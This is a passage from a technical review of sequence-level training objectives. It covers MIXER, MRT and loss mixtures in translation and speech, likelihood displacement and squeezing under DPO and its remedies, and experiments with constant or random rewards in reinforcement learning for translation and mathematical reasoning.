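In translation, the method without a reward gained 2.4 points and MIXER gained 3.0, so most of MIXER's gain did not require training on BLEU. In headline generation, the method without a reward made results worse, while MIXER improved them by 3.2 points.

Unlike I-smoothing and F-smoothing, MIXER largely removes cross-entropy by the end of training. It uses likelihood to find a good starting region and to slow the departure from it, but not to change the final objective. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the form of the schedule, the learning rate and the settings of its baseline. The paper's own method instead estimated the future reward of each partial caption by completing it several times, which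 made training faster and more stable.

### Permanent mixtures for translation and speech

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, kept the likelihood term throughout. They compared several ways of combining it with expected-error training, all starting from the same kind of likelihood-trained translation model. The weighted version minimises

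$$L_{\mathrm{weighted}} = \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{token}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{risk}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{risk}}$ is the expected error over a list of candidate translations. $L_{\mathrm{token}}$ is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which reserves a little of the target probability for words other than the reference word. A constrained version uses the expected error only for sentences whose token loss is no worse than under a fixed likelihood-trained model, and the token loss for all others. A third version chooses between the losses at random for each sentence.

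| Loss | BLEU, German–English |
|---|---|
| Token loss only | 32.21 |
| Expected error only | 32.45 |
| Random choice | 32.61 |
| Constrained | 32.79 |
| Weighted, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 32.85 |

Expected-error training alone gained 0.24 points, while the weighted mix gained 0.64. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.1 in a related comparison on the same task, so the mix is fairly clearly better than pure expected error, but the constrained and weighted versions are too close to tell apart. The related comparison also tested five sequence losses, including softmax-margin and a form of MMI over a candidate list, each mixed with the token loss. Their scores ranged only from 32.55 to 32.84, so adding the token loss mattered at least as much as the choice of sequence loss.

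The gain from sequence training also depended on the starting model. It was 0.64 points for a model first trained with label smoothing, but only 0.33 for one trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Edunov and colleagues believe label smoothing makes a better starting point because it leaves the probabilities less concentrated.

Mixing the losses also helped in summarisation. On Edunov and colleagues' validation data, the model trained with the weighted loss scored 18.05 ROUGE-2, compared with 17.34 for expected error alone. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, 2018) describes a similar mix of reinforcement learning and cross-entropy that made summaries more readable and still gave higher ROUGE scores than cross-entropy alone.

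A finding by Edunov and colleagues suggests why a likelihood term helps. Shen and colleagues had added the reference translation to the candidates in MRT, but Edunov and colleagues found that this could destabilise training. The model learned to give low probabilities to nearly all outputs while keeping the reference slightly more probable than the rest, and the candidates it generated became useless. A loss that renormalises probabilities over a list depends only on their ratios. If the probabilities of all listed outputs fall by a factor of 1,000, the loss does not change, but cross-entropy on the reference rises by $\log 1{,}000$, about 6.9.

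The same argument applies to MWER training, which also renormalises over a list, so its loss does not directly raise the probability of a correct transcript that is missing from the list. Prabhavalkar and colleagues used a cross-entropy term, which they compared to F-smoothing. They gave it a weight of only 0.01, but it still mattered for accuracy. Such weights are not comparable between methods because the losses have different scales. MWER counts word errors, while cross-entropy sums log-probabilities over all the characters in a transcript.

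The cross-entropy term remained standard. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) again describes it as important for stable training, and *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) still presents MWER together with cross-entropy. DPO also depends only on relative changes in probability, and some variants add a supervised loss on the preferred answer for the same reason.

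## When preferred outputs lose probability

DPO training often makes the preferred answer less probable. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the training data.

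The following example adapts one from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026). A prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison, in which B beat A.

| | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | C (not in the data) | DPO loss, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.318 |
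| Policy 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.318 |

Both trained policies make B twice as probable as A, so their losses are equal. Policy 1 moves probability from A to B. Policy 2 moves probability from both A and B to C, although the data contain nothing about C.

### The squeezing effect

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $r$. If the model can adjust each logit separately, the logits change by

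$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq r$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most probable of these tokens gets the largest increase. The table shows the result of one step with $\eta = 1$.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
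| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Lowering the probability of D, which was already almost zero, also lowers B and C, and only A gains. Lowering A raises all the others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called the concentration of probability on A the squeezing effect. They proved for logistic regression that the rejected label always falls and the most probable of the other labels always rises. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the rejected output is improbable, as it often is if another model or a person wrote it.

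Ren and Sutherland trained six language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers, and all of them lost probability during DPO. The probability shifted to the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answer. The average log-probability of the sequences made up of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some tuned models repeat phrases.

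If improbable rejected answers cause the damage, making them more probable beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore trained the model on both answers with cross-entropy before starting DPO. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a win rate of 47% against the usual procedure. With ChatGPT as the judge, its win rate was 69% after four passes of DPO and 67% after six. With Claude as the judge, it was 60% after four passes and 54% after six.

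*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes squeezing to the curvature of the loss. Updates that push an output down enlarge prediction errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. The paper's remedy counteracts this growth by computing each gradient at slightly shifted output-layer weights. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of preferred answers and stopped the most probable answers from becoming more probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and defines a score for each token that identifies harmful tokens before the update.

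### Similar answers and opposite meanings

Displacement can also occur when the rejected answer is probable. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the condition for a single step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

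$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

This is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is sufficiently larger.

For example, suppose a model answers "No", "Never" or "Yes", and a single number describes how negative each word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". A word's logit is this number times the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state by a multiple of $1 - 2 = -1$. Moving the state by −1 changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1. Probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 would then become 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The step makes the model less negative, which raises the probability of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", even though "No" was the preferred answer.

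Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and the preferred and dispreferred answers were one word each. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall of preferred answer | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
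| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, as in the last row, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Displacement occurred even with one prompt and one-word answers, so it doesn't require long answers or conflicts between training examples.

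For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = s_w \cdot s_l - \lVert s_w \rVert^2$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. This is the condition of Jian and colleagues with the sign reversed and internal states in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues sorted a public preference dataset by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. Training on higher-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict displacement.

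In their most serious example, from safety training, they sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt and trained the model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models had generated these answers themselves, so on-policy data alone does not prevent preferred outputs from losing probability.

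An unwanted shift can also occur when preferred answers gain probability. Jian and colleagues trained a small model on answers to "11 × 12", with five correct answers as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected. They left out the starting model's most probable answer. DPO made the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

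### Changing the data or the loss

Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answer also prevented the fall, but filtering increased refusals more. The supervised version minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

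With this term, the two policies in the opening example no longer have the same loss. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the term is 0.76 for Policy 1 and 1.61 for Policy 2.

**Conserving the pair's probability.** A supervised loss always pushes the preferred answer up. Im and colleagues instead penalise any change in the total probability of the two answers:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

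The bars mark per-token averages (geometric means), because long answers would otherwise have negligible probability. The penalty is zero for Policy 1, which leaves the total at 0.7, and $0.72\lambda$ for Policy 2, which lowers it to 0.3.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues found that a few tokens caused much of the displacement. After DPO, most tokens' log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically around −10. If 199 tokens each gain 0.02 and one loses 10, the answer's log-probability falls by about 6, even though nearly every token became more probable. The penalty's gradient is largest for improbable tokens, so it mainly corrects these outliers. Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks for this model.

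*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence from which DPO is derived. Its general penalty is the average of $f(t)$ under the reference policy, where $t$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability. KL uses $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$, not at $t = 1$.

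Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the data. Under this penalty, if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as every answer in the data, the best policy gives each of those answers at most 37% of its reference probability. Avoiding this requires a penalty function $f(t)$ whose minimum lies at 1 or above, where $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. Their method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$. It works like DPO with $\beta$ divided by $t$, so halving an answer's probability doubles its effective $\beta$.

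They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured win rates against the starting model on 512 posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Passes through the data | DPO (%) | SquaredPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO prevented the deterioration but barely improved on the starting model, and DPO did as well when stopped after one pass. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that fell during the first pass kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The condition on $f$ is necessary for preventing displacement, but Pipano and colleagues did not prove that it is sufficient.

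**Gating the rejected answer.** Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the downward push once a rejected answer has become improbable. They multiply its log-ratio by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $s = 0.02$. It also slows the growth of the margin in the loss, so the preferred answer continues to receive a useful gradient. A second version uses the answer's least probable tokens in place of the average.

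The table shows changes in log-probability for a model with 410 million parameters. IPO trains toward a fixed margin, Cal-DPO pulls each answer's implicit reward toward a fixed target, and DPO-Shift scales down the rejected term equally for all pairs.

| Method | Change in margin | Change in preferred answers | Change in unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after cross-entropy on both answers | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
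| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least probable tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Ren and Sutherland's preparatory training on both answers protected unrelated answers somewhat but did not help the preferred ones. Cal-DPO, which has no gate, achieved nearly the same result as gating. The size of the problem varied greatly between models. On the same dataset, DPO lowered preferred answers by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. In comparisons judged by language models, the gated versions won 52% to 69% of the time, but with only 30 prompts, many of these results could be ties.

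### A steady preferred likelihood with lost abilities

Keeping preferred answers probable does not protect all of the model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss and a supervised term of weight 0.5. In most pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without the figures and dates.

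Eight runs with different random seeds gave similar likelihoods. By the end, the average log-ratio per token was +0.05 for preferred answers and −14.2 for rejected ones. More than 96% of the margin therefore came from making rejected answers less likely. Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 items each.

| Task | Accuracy before DPO (%) | Accuracy after DPO (%) | Change in log-probability of correct answer, per token |
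|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call in JSON format | 98.8 | 95.2 | −1.04 |
| Route a query to one of five labels | 93.8 | 63.6 | −1.47 |

Routing accuracy was lowest partway through training, at 58.7%, when the model often produced made-up labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. The preference data contained no routing examples, so the supervised term did not cover the correct labels. Missing coverage cannot fully explain the result, because the data contained no extraction examples either. Yuan did not test a version without the supervised term, so it is unclear whether the preference loss, the supervised loss or their combination lowered routing accuracy.

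### Three different anchors

Three terms that keep a tuned model from drifting are easy to confuse. The last two columns of the table give their unweighted values for the policies in the opening example.

| Anchor | Term added to the loss | Outputs that it covers | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to the reference policy | $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$ | Whatever the policy produces for the training prompts | 0.08 | 0.37 |
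| Supervised loss on preferred outputs | $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y_w)]$ | Preferred answers in the data | 0.76 | 1.61 |
| Pretraining data mixed into reinforcement learning | $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}[\log \pi_\theta(t)]$ | General text $t$ from the pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ | – | – |

The KL penalty is lower for Policy 1 because Policy 2 moves so much probability to C. DPO is derived from an objective with this penalty, but its loss on a fixed pair depends only on the log-ratios of the two answers and is the same for both policies. Developers therefore cannot assume that offline DPO penalises a shift toward unseen answers as an explicit KL penalty would.

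A reference policy can also weaken useful updates. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy prefers the rejected answer by 3 in log-probability, while the current policy still prefers it by 1. The policy has improved by 2, so DPO's gradient weight has dropped to 0.12 even though the policy still ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, proposed HyPO, which treats the reference policy as neutral when it prefers the rejected answer. In this example, that raises the weight to 0.73. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. They also found that even a stronger reference policy preferred the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs.

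The supervised loss pulls the preferred answer's probability toward one, whatever its reference probability was. The pretraining term acts on other text, so it can help preserve general language skills but does not directly stop the preferred answer from losing probability. Yuan's study used only the supervised anchor, with the reference policy entering through the DPO loss, so its result provides little evidence about the other two anchors.

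### Correct transcripts and merely better answers

Speech and translation researchers also used likelihood terms against this kind of drift. F-smoothing and a supervised term in DPO both add cross-entropy on one output to a loss based on relative scores. Cross-entropy pushes down every other token in proportion to its probability, including runaway silence in speech recognition and the most probable token that squeezing promotes in DPO. This parallel follows from the algebra, but I-smoothing is only an analogy because it adds statistics to individual Gaussians rather than a loss on outputs.

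Translation researchers observed a form of displacement before DPO existed. Including the reference among the candidates led a model to lower the probability of nearly all outputs, so Edunov and colleagues left the reference out of their candidate lists.

The likelihood term in speech recognition trains the model towards a human transcript, which is nearly always correct, whereas the one in DPO trains it towards the preferred answer, which is only the better of two and may still be bad. In the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, both answers in some pairs complied with an unsafe request, so a supervised loss on the preferred one trains the model to comply. This may be one reason why filtering worked better than the supervised loss, although they did not test that explanation.

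A stronger supervised term also makes the model imitate the preferred answers more closely, so its value depends on their quality. Speech engineers could safely return to the likelihood solution because it was already a working recogniser trained on correct outputs. If the preferred answers are mediocre, strengthening the supervised term can limit how much the model improves.

### When displacement is harmless or useful

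A preferred answer has to lose probability if much better answers exist. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equal probability and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives them probabilities of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If the data include only the two weaker answers, the preferred one should still fall from 0.33 to 0.11, and a supervised loss on that answer would oppose this improvement.

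Displacement may also barely change the content of answers, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. The outlier tokens found by Im and colleagues could also explain this, because a few unlikely word choices can greatly lower the probability of one exact answer while the model gets better at giving good answers in other words.

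DPO cannot ensure that probability taken from the pair goes to better answers, because its loss contains no information about any other answers. Under squeezing, that probability goes to whatever the model already favoured. This helps if the favoured answer was good but otherwise reinforces a mistake.

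## Whether the reward or a sharper distribution produces the gain

The squeezing effect concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely. Translation researchers raised a similar suspicion about reinforcement learning in 2019. If training mainly makes likely tokens likelier, BLEU could rise even when the reward carries no information about which translations are good. They tested this by replacing the reward with a constant, and researchers now run similar controls on language models with random rewards.

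Peakiness is the concentration of probability on the few most likely tokens. Researchers measure it by the probability of the top token, the total probability of the top ten, or entropy, which falls as the distribution becomes peakier. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the softmax temperature squares these numbers and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A system that samples its output then picks the first token 78% of the time instead of 60%, which helps if that token is right and hurts if it is wrong. A system that always takes the top token produces the same output as before.

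### A constant reward in translation

A constant reward should teach a model nothing on average, but individual updates still change the model. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is always 1 and the step size is 1. If the model samples A, the logits move by +0.2 and −0.2, and A's probability becomes 0.86. If it samples B, they move by −0.8 and +0.8, and A's probability becomes 0.45. These logit changes cancel when weighted by how often they occur. But the model samples A four times out of five, and translation training rarely samples from the same context more than a handful of times, so the top token gains probability in most contexts.

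Choshen and colleagues first simulated the output layer of a translation model, with 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real system. One update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. They then used an informative reward of 2 for the correct token, 1 for the other tokens that started in the top ten, and 0 for the rest. A correct token that started in second place became the most probable. One that started third or fourth did not become the most probable within 100,000 updates, and those that started lower hardly gained probability even after a million. MRT showed the same pattern, with only a small rise in peakiness. Real training should do worse, because the simulation used a reward without noise and a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one.

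They then trained a German–English system with REINFORCE and a BLEU reward. Before training, when the system's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. With the BLEU reward, average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward of 1, BLEU rose to 30.72. Under both rewards, some correct tokens moved from second place to first, and the other ranks changed little.

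Choshen and colleagues suspected that peakiness, not the reward, produced at least part of the gain. They also found that the system stopped learning when they subtracted a constant from the reward to make its average zero, although this normally speeds up learning. However, they never changed peakiness while holding the reward fixed, and the gain was only 0.4 points.

### Baselines, temperature and a new domain

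*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) ran the missing comparisons. It trained two German–English models to translate talks, with BLEU as the reward. One had already been trained on the same talks, so the task was in-domain. The other had been trained on data for a news translation competition, so the talks were a new domain.

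They also varied exploration, meaning how often a model samples outputs to which it assigns low probability. Sampling temperatures above 1 increase exploration, and those below 1 reduce it. In other runs they allowed negative rewards. BLEU is never negative, so plain REINFORCE raises the probability of every translation it samples, however bad. One version subtracted the average of past rewards as a baseline. If that average is 0.3, a translation that scores 0.1 gets a reward of −0.2 and becomes less likely. Another version rescaled the rewards in each batch to run from −0.5 to 0.5.

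The table gives the relative rise in the top token's average probability and BLEU with a beam of five. Policy gradient here means REINFORCE with one sample per sentence, while MRT used five samples.

| Training | Rise in top token, in-domain (%) | BLEU, in-domain | Rise in top token, new domain (%) | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 34.12 | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 1.0 | 34.13 | 115.3 | 20.35 |
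| Policy gradient | 24.8 | 34.24 | 88.6 | 22.62 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 16.9 | 34.15 | 78.9 | 21.58 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 29.7 | 34.26 | 95.1 | 23.82 |
| Rescaled rewards | 24.4 | 34.30 | 87.8 | 23.50 |
| Baseline | 27.8 | 34.40 | 94.7 | 24.53 |
| Baseline, temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 34.51 | 95.0 | 24.86 |
| MRT | 32.9 | 34.68 | 103.7 | 27.08 |

In-domain gains were at most about half a BLEU point. In the new domain, the best policy gradient run gained 4.5 points and MRT gained 6.7. Supervised training on the reference translations reached 29.38, so MRT achieved about three quarters of the supervised gain from BLEU scores alone.

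In the new domain, training with a constant reward raised peakiness more than any other method but did not improve BLEU. The score exactly matches the starting model's, probably because scores only got worse during training and the researchers kept the first checkpoint. With a lower learning rate, the gain was 0.09 BLEU. Training the model on its own translations of the talks, with no reward, raised the top token's probability by 99% and also failed to improve BLEU.

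Among the runs with a real reward, BLEU and peakiness tended to rise together. Those runs alone could not show which caused the other, but the two controls show that greater peakiness is not enough to raise BLEU. The in-domain results with a beam of one also support this conclusion. BLEU rose from 33.49 to as much as 34.52, and uniformly lowering the temperature cannot change the output of a system that always takes the top token.

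Several of the original claims still hold. Reinforcement learning makes translation models peakier, and it achieves little when a model has already learned from the references for the same data. The proof that MRT does not maximise expected reward is also still valid, although MRT gave the best results in both settings. The claim that gains are unrelated to the reward does not hold in the new domain. It is still unclear whether it holds for the small gains in the first study, whose constant-reward result did not recur.

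Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that a higher temperature moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, so low-ranked tokens can in principle move up. Like MIXER, though, the method still needs to start from a likelihood-trained model.

### Exposure bias and hallucination

Sequence training may also help by correcting exposure bias. In likelihood training, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. It may therefore learn to rely too much on the preceding words. After one wrong word, it can hallucinate a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. MRT avoids the mismatch because it trains on the model's own samples.

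Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles (*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*). German speakers judged 500 of these translations per system. The table shows models with and without label smoothing.

| Training | BLEU, medical | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, other domains (%) |
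|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35 |
| Likelihood, then MRT | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing, then MRT | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26 |

MRT made no difference on medical texts, where only 1% to 2% of the baseline translations were hallucinations. In the other domains it cut hallucinations by up to a fifth. For a German sentence meaning "We found him", the likelihood-trained model wrote "Do not pass it", apparently because it was trained on medical texts. The MRT model wrote "We have found it".

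Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities of out-of-domain reference translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. The likelihood-trained model gave clearly higher probability to the references only at the first few tokens, so it penalized a hallucination little after its opening. MRT widened the gap at later tokens.

This also helps explain why translations can get worse when beam search considers more candidates. A wide beam is more likely to keep a hallucination with an improbable opening, which can end up scoring higher than the good translations. With a beam of 50, the label-smoothed model hallucinated in 39% of translations before MRT and in 32% after it.

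MRT trains the model on its own outputs and also teaches it which are better. Wang and Sennrich had no constant-reward control, so they could not separate the effects of these two changes. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's failed attempt to train a model on its own translations suggests that training on them is not enough, but they measured BLEU, not hallucinations. GRPO-trained speech recognisers also invented fewer words when transcribing unfamiliar meetings, which fits the same explanation but leaves the same uncertainty about which change is responsible.

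### Random rewards on reasoning tasks

A similar dispute began in 2025 over language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer to a mathematics or coding problem. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a constant reward, so researchers use random rewards instead. The average update before clipping is zero, as with a constant reward in REINFORCE, because the reward does not depend on the answer.

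Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Random rewards improved accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding incorrect answers improved it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct formatting improved it by 13.8. The same rewards often produced no gain for Llama3 or OLMo2.

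Their explanation is that GRPO's clipping favours what the model already does. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 earns no further reward for rising above 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, so clipping never restricts its rise. The share of Qwen's answers that reason in program code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%, and such answers are more often correct.

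Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and doubted this explanation. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. A Llama model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 also improved, rising without clipping from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training collapsed.

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, they put the expected loss of useful signal at $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. For 16 samples, this is 4 with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with 14, but it is also 1.75 with only 2. This loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average nothing useful remains. The formula may help explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but it does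 not identify a source of improvement.

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers. The Llama result does not rule this out, because Chen and colleagues note that both the base model and the teacher behind that result show contamination on MATH-500.

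Newly generated problems are a better test because memorised test questions cannot explain gains on them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took published checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo-2's training and trained each on synthetic arithmetic problems. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, accuracy started at 2.5%; correct rewards added an average of 79.5 percentage points and random rewards added 4.3. After a little further training on more selective data, accuracy started at 13.5% and random rewards added 26.8 points.

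However, the effect varied widely between runs and checkpoints. Four of the eight random-reward runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9, so the gain does not depend only on how many correct answers happen to receive a reward. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while no run without the instruction exceeded 23%. Picking the best run requires the correct answers, so this result does not show what a developer without them should expect.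 Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably.

Random rewards can also do serious harm. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared training with random rewards on a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts and on a broad set of 10,000 mixed ones. Qwen improved with the narrow set, but with the broad set it barely changed on one mathematics test and got worse on another. For a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3, the narrow set lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from 65% to 62%. With the broad set, its scores fell on every measure. The two sets differ in size as well as subject, so repetition may matter as much as narrowness.

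The two fields share the same algebra, but the rest of the comparison with translation is an analogy. In both, an uninformative reward sometimes worked as well as a real one on a familiar benchmark but did much worse on a task where the model had more to learn.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy so large that the model produces nearly the same output every time, which leaves reinforcement learning with few different outputs to compare. If a model produces its most likely translation 98% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 samples contain only that translation and give GRPO no learning signal.

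Supervised tuning can bring a model close to this state before reinforcement learning begins. The *Omnilingual MT* team reports low entropy and vanishing gradients when it applied standard GRPO to its supervised-tuned translation models. It switched to a variant called DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) and made several changes:

- **Asymmetric clipping.** The upper limit on a token's probability ratio is looser than the lower one. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.28, for example, lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012.
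- **Dynamic sampling.** Training replaces groups whose outputs all earn the same reward, so that every group provides a gradient.
- **Larger groups.** With 64 samples, only 27% of groups in the example above would contain nothing but the favourite translation.
- **A KL penalty.** The team added this back to keep the model near its supervised-tuned version.

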